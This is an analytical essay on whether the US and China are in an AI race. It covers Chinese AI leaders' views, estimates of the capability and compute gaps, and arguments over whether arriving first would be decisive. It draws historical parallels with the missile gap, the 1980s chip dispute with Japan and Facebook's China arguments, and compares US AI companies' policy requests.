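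Executives also know what can happen if they criticize policy. In October 2020 Jack Ma, Alibaba's co-founder, attacked China's financial regulators in a speech in Shanghai, and within two weeks the authorities had stopped a record-breaking share sale planned by his payments company, Ant. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that officials had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal secrets or that the Americans would detain them. Avoiding such trips gives them fewer chances to explain themselves to foreigners.

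All this makes their silence about political systems hard to interpret. Some may not care about the subject, and others may support their government's system but see no need to say so. Any who would prefer a democracy can't say that in public.

### Compared with the Americans

| Question | American company heads | Chinese company heads and researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Who is the rival? | Mostly China's government, or authoritarian states in general | OpenAI, Nvidia and other Chinese labs |
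| What would winning mean? | Democracies setting the rules, or the world building on American technology | Original research, wide use abroad and less dependence on American chips |
| What do they ask of the state? | Chip controls or chip sales, data centers, power, and stricter or looser rules | Little in public, beyond better conditions for research |
| What do they say about safety? | Amodei and Altman often discuss catastrophic risks | Some discuss public anxiety about AI, but few dwell on catastrophe |

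The two sides differ most in whom they are trying to beat. Amodei wrote in 2025 that companies in democracies needed better models than China's "if we want to prevail", as Amadori and colleagues quote him. Liang spoke of catching up with another company, which can happen without any change in how governments treat their citizens. He said that "OpenAI is not a god" and would not necessarily stay ahead forever.

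American executives also ask their government to hold the other side back. Rendall and colleagues note that Zuckerberg wrote in August 2026 of actions that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei repeated his call for export controls in September. Tang made a much milder request at the Beijing conference, asking the government to help give talented people more time for real innovation.

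However, the contrast makes Chinese companies seem more independent than they are. They have less need to lobby in public when a state fund invests in them, and they can leave the political argument to the government. China's foreign ministry responded two days after Amodei warned that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger", according to The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026).

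Liang spent four hours with investors, and according to ChinaTalk, the dangers of AGI never came up. At the January conference, Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin, said that giving up on AGI would mean giving up the upper limit of human civilization, and that fear must not halt progress. He took the argument from a conversation with Kimi, his company's model. The computer scientist Zhang Bo, who closed the conference, acknowledged widespread anxiety that AI might surpass people. Zhipu signed international safety commitments in Seoul in 2024, so a company's policies can be more cautious than its founder's speeches.

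Kanchwala reported in *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* that in December 2026 several Chinese experts rejected Amodei's and Altman's calls to slow down. They wanted innovation to continue alongside safety measures and global cooperation. The experts, among them Gao Wen, Gong Ke and Xue Lan, lead research institutes or teach at universities, so they cannot make commitments for Liang or Yang. Yang's remark about fear suggests that he would be hard to persuade to slow down, but he made it eight months before Amodei's call.

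## Is there a race of the kind these leaders describe?

Yang, Liang and Wu all want to build AGI, so their companies compete with OpenAI and Anthropic. Altman and Amodei describe a larger contest, between political systems. For that contest to be a race, both governments would have to be trying to reach superintelligence first, they would have to be close enough for the result to be in doubt, and reaching it first would have to be decisive. *Counter considerations on AI arms races*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objects that people usually argue about whether there is a race and give the other assumptions less attention. There is good evidence that the two countries' models are close. The evidence that Beijing is trying to reach superintelligence first is much weaker, and the claim that being first would be decisive is still a forecast.

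### Is Beijing trying to get there first?

*The Most Dangerous Fiction*, a paper that became a book chapter in 2026, is the best-known case against the race story. Its author, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, studies AI governance at Cambridge. He concludes that the story of China racing America to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", as quoted by Rendall and colleagues. He argues that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and finds that people in China mostly describe AI development differently. The Wire China published a similar argument that the race to AGI is real, but that American companies are running it against one another and using the prospect of Chinese AGI as a justification.

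He denies only that China has been trying to gain a permanent lead in AI, which is a narrower claim than his title suggests. He accepts that the two countries compete over AI. According to the passages that Amadori and colleagues quote, he also thinks it plausible that AI will at some point let whoever is ahead stay ahead indefinitely.

Much of the evidence comes from Chinese policy documents described in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive national plan for AI, never mentions AGI or superintelligence. Its goal is to get AI into industry, partly to help an economy with an aging population. The government wants AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70% penetration by 2027 and 90% by 2030, which are targets for use rather than capability. China's top economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine,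 electricity and the internet.

Transformer also reports that Beijing has made no concerted move to pool the country's computing power, which a state project would need to do to build AGI with the methods American labs favor. Some prominent Chinese scientists doubt those methods. Zhu Songchun, who heads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, thinks true AGI must have a body and interact with the physical world.

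Chinese labs also have much less money. DeepSeek raised about $7.4 billion in its first outside funding round, while Anthropic raised $81 billion when it went public in November 2026.

These sources are less independent than they look. Much of the Transformer article is based on a paper that its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh and others, and the paper by Rendall and colleagues has three authors, two of whom had already argued against racing elsewhere. Published plans are also weak evidence about secret ones. The point about computing power is stronger, because a crash program would need enormous numbers of scarce chips, and the labs that lost them would notice. Lin complained that his team at Alibaba spent most of its compute on existing commitments, which seems unlikely in a country putting everything into superintelligence.

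There is also evidence, however, that China's leaders have some interest in AGI. In April 2023 the Politburo, the party's top policymaking body, called for attention to its development. The five-year plan of March 2026 says China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", though "explore" is a cautious verb. The Chinese term translates more literally as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", so it could mean something close to Amodei's country of geniuses or just versatile software.

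Amadori and colleagues cite a government announcement of 1 trillion yuan for AI and robotics. That is about $140 billion, roughly what Meta alone planned to spend in 2026, and much of it could go to factory robots. The state AI fund's stake in DeepSeek is more relevant because DeepSeek says it is building AGI, but the stake is small.

The Chinese military is buying AI. Researchers at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology collected more than 2,800 AI-related contract awards that the military published in 2023 and 2024. These purchases give the Pentagon good reason to worry about drones, targeting and intelligence analysis. But we can learn little from them about superintelligence, because an army would want those tools whether or not anyone expected to build superintelligence.

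The change since late 2025 is harder to dismiss. NBC News reported in October 2025 that people in China were starting to talk about superintelligence, soon after Wu made it Alibaba's stated goal. Ó hÉigeartaigh's account described China better when he first wrote it than it does now. Still, as late as autumn 2026, Rendall and colleagues saw no obvious public sign that China was racing to build superintelligence.

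The US government's intentions are inconsistent. In 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, and President Trump has written "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" But Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction", according to Transformer, and Sacks, the former White House adviser, said winning meant having the world run on American technology. The government also approved the H200 chip for China, which it would be unlikely to have done if it thought superintelligence was close and decisive. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, don't think a race to AGI has begun. Rendall and colleagues add that neither country has the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race.

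Ferguson (2026), a historian at Stanford's Hoover Institution, disagrees and sees two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* contrasts the several contests China has entered with America's obsession with AGI. Its author told Transformer that China's contests concern efficiency, adoption and building AI into physical products. This suggests that Ferguson and Ó hÉigeartaigh could both be partly right, since the superpowers can be rivals in all these areas without both heading for superintelligence.

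Nobody seriously disputes that AI companies are racing each other, and Amodei's figures support that part of Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument. On November 30, 2026, Amodei said Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks to tighten safety*, he called this "very substantial in a race" whose leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He put the main Chinese companies further back. If he is right, other American companies are more likely than Chinese ones to overtake Anthropic during the delay.

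### How a race story can make itself true

Suppose Chinese officials at first see AI as a technology like electricity. They then hear American executives say that whoever builds superintelligence first will dominate everyone else, and they see Washington restrict chip exports and talk of winning. They may decide that the Americans know something about the technology, or that they can't risk letting a hostile government build superintelligence alone. If they respond by pooling compute and funding a national AGI project, Americans will cite the project as proof that China was racing all along.

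A Chinese official can't easily tell how far Washington has gone in this direction. Ó hÉigeartaigh points out that some Americans want to win a race to superintelligence while others only want to stay ahead in an important technology, and that the two groups can support many of the same measures. A ban on advanced chips looks the same to Beijing whichever group prevailed.

Something like this happened with nuclear weapons, when a mostly imaginary race with Germany helped bring about a real one with the Soviet Union. The United States started the Manhattan Project largely because it feared a German bomb. By late 1944, Allied investigators had learned that Germany was nowhere near having one, but the work continued. Reports from Soviet spies had already helped persuade Stalin to start his own program.

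*Counter considerations on AI arms races* notes that American advocates of racing usually answer that China would race whatever the United States did. That could be true, and Beijing's goal of leading in AI by 2030 long predates Altman's and Amodei's statements about democracies. But wanting to lead in a technology is different from committing the country's computing power to superintelligence. The claim that China will do that regardless needs evidence from Chinese decisions, which so far mostly point toward adopting AI.

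### How far behind are Chinese models?

Whatever Beijing intends, Chinese companies are close behind American ones, though estimates of the gap range from a few months to about a year. The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one index and uses it to calculate how much earlier an American model reached the same score as each Chinese model. It has done a similar calculation for open-weight models from all countries.

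Two governments have made their own comparisons. The UK AI Security Institute tests how well models perform cyber tasks. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests Chinese models in several fields, and in May 2026 it published an evaluation of DeepSeek's V4 Pro. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reported that Amodei gave his figure in his November essay.

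| Source | What the figure compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Open-weight models from any country with the best models overall | About 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI, early 2026 | Chinese models with the best American ones | 7 months on average since 2023, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| UK AI Security Institute | Performance on cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek's V4 Pro with the American frontier | About 8 months |
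| Amodei, November 2026 | Leading American models with Chinese ones | Rarely more than 6 to 12 months |

Epoch's two numbers differ partly because the open-weight figure includes Meta's Llama models, which are American and were often the best open models before DeepSeek's rise. Including them makes China look closer than it was.

The measured gap also depends on the choice of tests. Developers can train their models for well-known public tests, and a model distilled from a stronger one may do well on familiar questions and worse on new ones. DeepSeek's published results put V4 Pro closer to the frontier than CAISI's did. CAISI belongs to a government that wants American models to win, but it used some tests that developers had not seen, which is a good reason to give its figure more weight than a company's own.

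All the measurements also depend on which models testers can get. American labs use their best models internally before releasing them, so comparing public models probably understates the American lead, unless Chinese labs hold theirs back for just as long. But the Epoch and CAISI figures predate Kimi K3, which came out in July 2026 and may have narrowed the gap.

Amodei sees Anthropic's unreleased models, but he didn't explain how he reached his estimate. He said "rarely more than," so the usual gap could be shorter. A close race makes a six-week delay look like a sacrifice and export controls look urgent, so he had some reason to choose a low number. But his estimate fits the other figures and is well short of the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes for by 2028.

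The gap in compute is much wider. Anthropic says democracies have a substantial lead in compute, which it calls the most important ingredient for frontier models. Epoch surveyed large AI computing clusters in 2025 and found about 75% of their capacity in the United States and 15% in China, a ratio of five to one. The survey covered only 10% to 20% of the world's total capacity, and Epoch counted clusters by location, so chips a Chinese company rents in Malaysia did not count as Chinese. Scott Alexander estimated the ratio at ten to one.

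These ratios imply a larger gap in capability than anyone has measured. If training costs fall fourfold a year, as Amodei estimated in 2025, a country with a fifth of the compute should be about 14 months behind, and one with a tenth about 20 months. Smuggled and rented chips, distillation, published research and skillful engineering could each explain part of why the measured gap is smaller. Competing American labs also split their country's compute and use much of it to serve customers, so the national ratio exaggerates any one lab's advantage. The discrepancy weakens the case for treating compute as a direct measure of who is winning, though Chinese labs might be closer still if they had more chips.

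### Would arriving first be decisive?

A lead of six to 12 months would matter little in most industries. Those who think it could decide the future of the world rely on the dominance doctrine, which holds that any gap can only grow once AI takes over improving AI. Amadori and colleagues note that shortages of chips or energy might not stop this, because AI could help design faster chips.

The doctrine is right that the gap in capability would grow, but the follower might not fall further behind in time. Suppose the leader is nine months ahead when its AI takes over the research, and progress becomes ten times as fast. Over the next nine months, the leader will make as much progress as it would have made in seven and a half years at the old pace. The follower will then reach the point where the leader sped up, and speed up too. It will still be nine months behind, though the difference in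 capability will be much larger. The lead becomes permanent only if the leader uses its temporary advantage to stop the follower, or if the follower can't speed up as much.

China might well be unable to speed up as much, because AI systems that do research need chips to run. A lab with a tenth of the compute can run a tenth as many copies and test far fewer of their ideas. The compounding argument is therefore strongest when leaders combine it with export controls, as Amodei does.

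Some compounding has probably begun, with AI helping to build better AI. In the autumn of 2026 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought much of the speedup came from AI's help, WPXI reported. But Anthropic has not pulled away from OpenAI or Google, which presumably get similar help from their own models. Chinese labs can also use AI for research, including American AI if they get past the bans.

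Amodei also wants to slow the process on which a permanent lead depends. If American labs obeyed the speed limits he proposed in November and Chinese labs ignored them, compounding could favor China. This helps explain why he wants coordination with China as well as chip controls.

Even a country with a very large lead in AI would have to defeat a rival that has nuclear weapons. James Fearon, a political scientist, argues that countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent, and that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. Rendall and colleagues reply that something can be hard to imagine without being improbable, and compare people guessing at superintelligence's methods to gorillas guessing at ours. The comparison is a fair warning against confidence, but it applies equally to people who are sure that the leading country would win, and it doesn't show that a decisive weapon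 exists.

The follower could also try to stop the leader. If Chinese leaders believed that the United States was nine months from being able to disarm them, they would have a strong reason to sabotage its data centers or threaten war. Rendall and colleagues doubt that either country would attack a nuclear power over research that looked harmless. But they point out that the United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba, and they think leaders would be more willing to take such a risk if they could see AI improving itself.

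The rival view is that AI will change the balance of power mainly through widespread use. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding has argued that past industrial revolutions favored the countries that spread general-purpose technologies such as electricity most widely, rather than those that invented them first. China has strengths that could help it use AI widely. It generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States, and in 2024 it installed about 295,000 industrial robots, compared with 34,000 in the United States. A factory in Shenzhen can usually inspect parts with a model that is eight months old rather than the world's best.

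In this view, being first to a capability brings some extra sales and a temporary military advantage. *The Myth of the AI Race*, in *Foreign Affairs*, argues that neither the United States nor China can achieve true technological dominance, and criticizes Washington for treating AI as a contest with a single finish line. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) goes further, arguing that the contest with China isn't a race and isn't worth running as one.

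The two sides disagree mainly about how fast AI will improve. If it keeps improving at about its current pace, factories, power plants and trained workers will have time to affect the outcome, and the follower can adopt each advance soon after the leader does. If AI does a decade of research in a year, the leader might develop, before anyone else can respond, weapons or cyberattacks that need few new factories. Even then, it would have only months to build, test and use them, and it would have to keep control of the AI that designed them.

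If leads compound, the gap between American and Chinese models should widen as AI does more of the research at American labs. That hasn't clearly happened. Epoch's average for the period since 2023 is seven months, and Amodei's figure for late 2026 is still six to 12. The next year or two should be more informative, because METR's findings suggest that the speedup at Anthropic is recent. But if Congress tightens the chip rules at the same time, a wider gap could result from either the rules or a compounding lead.

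## Have other industries won policy by pointing to a foreign rival?

We may not know for years whether a lead in AI is decisive. Older American warnings about foreign rivals are easier to judge because the missile counts and market shares are now known. Three of them resemble the AI debate: the alarm about Soviet bombers and missiles in the 1950s, the chipmakers' campaign against Japan in the 1980s, and Facebook's warnings about China from 2018 to 2022. For each, I ask whether the threat was real, what the people warning of it wanted, what they got, and whether the policy worked.

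### The bomber and missile gaps

In July 1955 the Soviet air force flew heavy bombers over a Moscow air show, apparently sending some past twice. American intelligence soon predicted hundreds more within a few years. In 1956 Congress gave the Air Force roughly $900 million more than President Eisenhower had requested. U-2 spy planes began flying over the Soviet Union that summer and found far fewer bombers than the forecasts implied.

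The worry then moved to missiles. *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), a CIA history, reports that American officials began to fear in 1957 that the Soviet missile program had overtaken theirs. That August the Soviet news agency announced a successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could reach the United States. Two months later the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite.

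In 1960, American agencies disagreed widely about how many ICBMs the Soviets would soon have ready to launch. An internal note, *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (May 1961), lists their forecasts. In September 1961, with photographs from the first spy satellites, analysts sharply lowered the numbers in an estimate now available as the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961).

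| Forecast | Soviet ICBMs ready in mid-1961 | In mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force, 1960 | 200 | 700 |
| CIA, 1960 | 150 | 400 |
| Army and Navy, 1960 | 50 | 200 |
| Joint estimate, September 1961 | 10–25 (as of September) | 75–125 |
| Air Force dissent, September 1961 | About 50 | About 250 |

The Air Force's 1960 forecast for mid-1961 was therefore eight to 20 times too high. Even the new figure was too high, since later counts usually put the number at about four.

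The Air Force, which would operate America's own land-based missiles, gave the highest forecast of Soviet missile numbers. The Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, gave the lowest. But the CIA had no missiles to buy, and its forecast was much closer to the Air Force's, so self-interest can't explain the whole error. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'*, a 1968 talking paper, conceded that the agency's estimates had contributed to the scare, but put more of the blame on the impression that Soviet tests and space flights had made on analysts, politicians and the public.

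The analysts had also misjudged what Soviet leaders wanted to build. In the September estimate they concluded that Moscow had probably decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few of its cumbersome first ICBMs and wait for a smaller model, while Soviet propaganda encouraged foreigners to believe in a large force. They were confident that the Soviets had 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, most of them aimed at Europe, which posed a serious threat to America's allies but not the threat American politicians were describing.

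Those politicians had help from industry. In 1958 Senator Stuart Symington of Missouri, a former Air Force secretary, challenged the CIA's figures with higher ones from Thomas Lanphier, a former aide of his who was by then an executive at Convair, which made the Atlas missile. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960. According to Military Wiki, a volunteer-written site, the CIA's director told Kennedy and his running mate, Lyndon Johnson, that July that the estimates differed. If so, Kennedy knew the gap was disputed, though nobody could yet have told him for certain that it didn't exist.

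The Air Force and its contractors got much of what they wanted. Kennedy's administration expanded the missile program and kept expanding it after the September estimate. The United States eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles, although some generals had asked for several times as many. It is hard to say the policy worked, because it was meant to close a gap that had never existed. It may also have made the rivalry worse. Many historians think Nikita Khrushchev put missiles in Cuba in 1962 partly to make up for America's large advantage in ICBMs. The Soviet Union then built up its own force rapidly until it caught up.

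### American chipmakers against Japan

Japan's chip industry was much easier to observe. Its share of the world market for DRAMs, the standard memory chips in computers, rose from under 30% in 1978 to a peak of 75% in 1986, according to *Trade Policies and the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin, 1996). The American share fell from 70% to 20%. All but two of the American companies that sold DRAMs to other firms stopped making them.

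Irwin, an economist critical of the chipmakers, had worked for President Reagan's Council of Economic Advisers, which was skeptical of them. But his figures show that people can misjudge a foreign rival's effect even when competition can be measured. American chipmakers lost money in 1985 largely because computer sales had slumped, and Japanese chipmakers lost money too. A government study he cites attributed three-quarters of the fall in American chipmakers' revenue to weak demand and a quarter to lost market share. Japan's share of all the chips Americans bought was only 12.3% in 1984 and 9.8% in 1986. Irwin adds that the import figures understate the pressure on American companies, because Japanese producers had pushed memory chip prices down everywhere.

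In June 1985, the Semiconductor Industry Association petitioned the US trade representative for a bigger share of the Japanese market and an end to "dumping", which means selling abroad at unfairly low prices. American companies had 55% of the European market but 11% of Japan's. The association filed under section 301 of the Trade Act, which the government had until then used only against the policies of foreign governments. It accused Japan's government of condoning anticompetitive practices, but it also blamed the structure of the Japanese market, where companies tended to buy from one another. Economists in the administration objected that the association had identified no current policy that kept American chips out. They also pointed out that the US government was spending ten times as much as Japan's on chip research, though mostly for defense.

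The chipmakers were divided. Small companies such as Micron sold memory chips and wanted higher prices, while IBM bought huge numbers of chips and wanted lower prices. IBM and other large buyers got the association to drop a demand for limits on Japanese imports before it filed the petition.

The Defense Department stayed neutral, partly because some officials liked buying cheap chips from an ally. The trade deficit helped the chipmakers more. In 1982, when the industry still looked healthy, the trade representative advised it not to file a petition. By 1985 Congress was threatening to pass its own trade bill, and the administration wanted to show it could be tough on Japan.

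The two governments reached an agreement in July 1986. Japan would prevent dumping, and the Commerce Department would set minimum prices for each Japanese company's sales in the United States. In a secret letter, Japan's government recognized the American industry's "expectation" that foreign companies would win slightly more than 20% of the Japanese market within five years. The American government treated this as a promise, but Japan's government didn't. In April 1987 Reagan imposed 100% tariffs on $300 million worth of Japanese goods because the administration thought Japan was breaking the agreement. The foreign share of the Japanese market rose from 8.5% in mid-1986 to 20.2% at the end of 1992, a year late.

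The agreement met its sales target, but it did little for the American memory chip industry. The companies that had abandoned DRAMs never returned. To raise prices, Japan's trade ministry told its companies to produce less, which made them a great deal of money when demand recovered. Irwin cites an estimate that the agreement cost American buyers $1.2 billion, while American chipmakers gained $260 million and foreign ones $835 million. The agreement also helped Samsung and other South Korean companies enter the market. American computer makers organized against the minimum prices in 1989, and the two governments dropped them in 1991.

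### Did Sematech work?

The chipmakers also got public money for research. In 1987 fourteen of them formed Sematech, a consortium to improve manufacturing methods. The Defense Department gave it $100 million a year, and its members matched that amount. The National Academies put the total federal contribution at about $850 million.

Economists still disagree about what this achieved. In *High Tech R&D Subsidies*, Irwin and Klenow found that Sematech led its members to cut their own research spending by about $300 million a year. They concluded that the companies were saving money by sharing work that each would otherwise have done alone, and saw no reason for taxpayers to subsidize this.

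Flamm and Wang, in *SEMATECH Revisited*, found errors in that study and could not reproduce many of its results. Twelve of the 71 companies in the sample weren't directly involved in making chips. Flamm and Wang also objected to treating lower spending as evidence against the subsidy. Suppose fourteen companies each plan to spend $1 million on the same problem but share one $1 million project instead. Total spending falls by $13 million, but every company still gets the result, and some may use the savings for research they could not otherwise afford. Flamm and Wang's own estimates were too imprecise to settle how much Sematech changed its members' research.

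Sematech's members kept paying after federal funding ended in fiscal 1996, and they paid more than before. They evidently found it useful, but they may not have needed the subsidy. *Implementing the CHIPS Act*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, credits Sematech with helping to revive the American chip industry. That is plausible, but CSIS was drawing lessons for a new government-backed chip research center, and the industry had other reasons to recover. Irwin points to the rapid growth of more complex and profitable chips, such as Intel's microprocessors, which Japanese companies did not dominate.

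### Facebook and the Chinese internet

Facebook, by contrast, mainly wanted the government to leave it alone. A news photographer captured Zuckerberg's notes for an April 2018 Senate hearing, which included the line that a breakup would strengthen Chinese companies. Until shortly before then, he had been trying to get Facebook into China, where the government had blocked it since 2009. In a speech at Georgetown University in October 2019, he said he had worked hard at this but could not agree with Beijing on terms. He then warned that six of the world's ten largest internet platforms were Chinese, and accused TikTok of censoring protests, which TikTok denied.

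TikTok was a serious competitor. In February 2022 Facebook reported its first fall in daily users, and Zuckerberg named TikTok as one reason for the company's troubles. The security concern also had a basis. That December TikTok's owner, ByteDance, admitted that employees had improperly obtained data about journalists while looking for the source of leaks.

But neither fact shows that breaking up Facebook would have helped China. The usual proposal was to separate Facebook from Instagram and WhatsApp, which would have left three American companies. Zuckerberg needed to explain why Instagram would compete less well with TikTok as an independent company. He could have argued that large companies can spend more on research, but he mostly asked people to accept that a weaker Facebook meant a stronger China.

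Facebook also paid others to make the case. It helped launch and fund the American Edge Project, an advocacy group whose advertisements warned that new rules for technology companies would hurt the United States in its competition with China. In March 2022 the Washington Post reported that Facebook's parent company, Meta, had hired Targeted Victory, a Republican consulting firm, to turn the public against TikTok. The firm placed opinion pieces and letters in local newspapers, and the letters gave no sign that a competitor was paying for the campaign. The firm also promoted stories about dangerous TikTok trends, although rumors of at least some of these trends had started on Facebook.

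It is unclear how much Meta's spending affected policy. The argument did not prevent the Federal Trade Commission and most states from suing in December 2020 to undo its purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp. Congress let the main bill restraining large technology platforms die in 2022, but Apple, Google and Amazon were lobbying against it too. In 2024 Congress ordered ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business or face a ban, but lawmakers had received classified briefings and had their own reasons for that vote.

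TikTok eventually did help Meta in court. In November 2025 a federal judge ruled that the commission had not proved Meta was a monopoly, largely because Meta had to compete with TikTok and YouTube. The judge treated the Chinese rival as ordinary competition, which is close to the opposite of arguing that Meta should be protected for the nation's sake.

It is harder to judge whether the policy worked here, because Meta mostly wanted the government not to act. Congress passed no general privacy law in these years. Such a law could have limited what both TikTok and Facebook did with Americans' data, so the government could have addressed concerns about surveillance without favoring either company.

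### What AI has in common with these cases

The missile gap is the best comparison for claims about what Beijing intends. American analysts knew that the Soviet Union could build ICBMs, heard its leaders boast about them, and assumed that it was building as many as it could. People who infer a Chinese drive for superintelligence from China's talent and its goal of leading by 2030 may be making the same mistake. Analysts corrected the error in 1961 by looking at what the Soviets had built. The nearest equivalent for AI is to look at where China's chips are going, which so far suggests mostly wide use of AI rather than a crash program.

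However, AI leaders are making a different claim from Kennedy's. He said America was behind, and satellite photographs could prove him wrong. Altman and Amodei say America is ahead but could lose its lead, so evidence that it leads doesn't refute them. Outsiders can also test Chinese models, and the tests show that the competition is close. An error as large as the Air Force's is therefore unlikely in judging today's models, though still possible in forecasting what they will lead to.

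The chipmakers' dispute resembles the commercial side of AI. The chipmakers also faced capable competitors with some government support and complained of copying. In 1984 Congress banned the unauthorized copying of chip designs at the industry's request, much as Anthropic now wants a clear law against distillation. Companies also disagreed depending on what they sold. IBM wanted cheap memory and Micron wanted expensive memory, just as Nvidia wants to sell chips to China and Anthropic wants to stop those sales.

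But the chipmakers asked for help while they were losing money, whereas the leading AI companies are growing very fast. Most of the chipmakers also wanted to sell more to their rival. Among the AI leaders, only Huang asks for that. Japan was an American ally that depended on access to the American market, so Washington could press it into an agreement. Beijing has shown less interest in buying what Huang wants to sell.

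The 1986 agreement met its targets without bringing American companies back to making memory chips. Export controls could similarly reduce the number of Nvidia chips in China without lengthening the American lead by much, if Huawei filled the gap or Chinese labs rented chips elsewhere. Congress would do better to judge the controls by what Chinese labs can train than by how many chip sales they prevent.

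Facebook is the closest precedent for AI companies that cite China when they oppose a rule. Zuckerberg made this argument again in 2026, when he warned that a month's delay for government review could endanger American leadership. The useful response is to ask how the particular rule would help a Chinese company, and by how much. Scott Alexander's estimate that current safety laws would cost 1–2% suggests that the harm from those laws would be small. A rule that delayed every new model for a year could do more harm.

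None of these comparisons fits Amodei well. The Air Force, the chipmakers and Facebook all pointed to a foreign rival when they asked for money, protection or freedom from rules. Amodei points to China when he asks for chip controls that would give American companies time for mandatory safety tests, including tests that could block Anthropic's own models. Other company heads have asked for regulation. In March 2019, Zuckerberg called for new internet rules on harmful content, elections, privacy and the right to move one's data, but he didn't say that competition with China made those rules necessary or possible.

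Like the others, though, Amodei is asking for a measure that would most immediately hurt someone else, in this case Nvidia and the Chinese labs. Congress could also accept only half of his proposal, tightening the chip controls but never requiring the safety tests. Anthropic would then get the protection from a foreign competitor that the chipmakers wanted, without the rules that make Amodei's case different from theirs.

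## Is it conviction or commercial interest?

Congress could judge Amodei's proposal more easily if it knew whether he and the other company heads believe what they say about China. But conviction is hard to distinguish from commercial interest because a sincere belief can also be profitable. Someone who believes that computing power will decide the balance of power will want to build huge data centers, and will sound convincing when asking investors for the money.

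Investors also select for such beliefs. Suppose half the founders of AI companies think AI is the most important technology in history and the other half think it is useful software. The believers will probably ask for more money, get more of it and attract staff who agree with them. Ten years later they will run most of the large companies that survive, though none of them has lied or changed his views. This could happen even if the belief were false, so an executive's sincerity is poor evidence that he is right, though he can be right even if he has an obvious commercial interest in the belief.

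Motives still matter, because they help to predict what a company will do when the argument stops paying. Three questions can help to judge them:

- Does the speaker bear a cost for the claim?
- Did the claim come before the interest?
- Does the speaker apply the claim where it hurts?

Evidence of either motive can mislead. A company may accept a loss this year to build a reputation that earns more later, and someone may notice a real danger only after going into business. People who break their own principles under pressure are often weak rather than insincere.

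### Four answers to the White House

In February 2025 the White House asked for comments on its planned AI Action Plan. The companies responded within a few weeks of each other, soon after DeepSeek released R1. OpenAI (2025) and Anthropic (2025) published their responses, as did Google in *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology Policy’s Request for Information* (2025). Meyer (2025) compared them in *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation*. Meta gave its response to a journalist, who quoted it in Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan*, and PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want* lists more of Meta's requests.

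Much of the argument about exports concerned President Biden's diffusion rule of January 2025. It let close allies import American AI chips freely, capped sales to most other countries and kept the ban on China. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How it invokes China | Names the Chinese Communist Party throughout, as a rival determined to overtake America by 2030 | Cites DeepSeek, chip smuggling and theft | Describes a "global AI competition" but names China only on patents | Calls open models essential to winning the race against China |
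| State AI laws | Preemption for companies that join a voluntary federal program | No request in Meyer's comparison | Preemption of laws on frontier models | Warns that differing state rules raise costs |
| Copyright | Protect training on copyrighted work as fair use | No request in Meyer's comparison | Keep fair use and similar exceptions | An executive order declaring training fair use |
| Power | Transmission lines, tax credits, loans, faster permits | 50 more gigawatts for AI by 2027 | Faster permits and more transmission | None reported |
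| Export controls | More countries in the top tier, without caps; strict controls on China | Add Nvidia's H20; let fewer chips go abroad without a license; fund enforcement | Lighter burdens on American cloud companies | None on open models |
| Testing | Voluntary | Government capacity to test any powerful model; mandatory tests if evidence shows critical risks | Voluntary, and by a company's home government | None reported |

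OpenAI and Google asked for similar things on copyright and state laws, but only OpenAI based its argument on China. Uber and JPMorgan Chase also wanted federal law to override state AI laws, and neither gave China as a reason in PYMNTS's summary. Most companies that operate in fifty states would like one set of rules, so OpenAI would probably have wanted a federal override even if China had no AI industry.

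Platformer, whose writer discloses that his boyfriend works at Anthropic, said OpenAI and Meta were using DeepSeek to justify policies they had sought before anyone had heard of it. The companies' earlier statements support this. By January 2024, OpenAI had told a British parliamentary committee that it could not train leading models without copyrighted material, an argument unrelated to China. In March 2024, Meta defended open models to the US Commerce Department partly by saying they would help poorer countries reach the United Nations' development goals (Meta, 2024). A year later, it told the White House that restricting open models would let Chinese companies set the world's standard.

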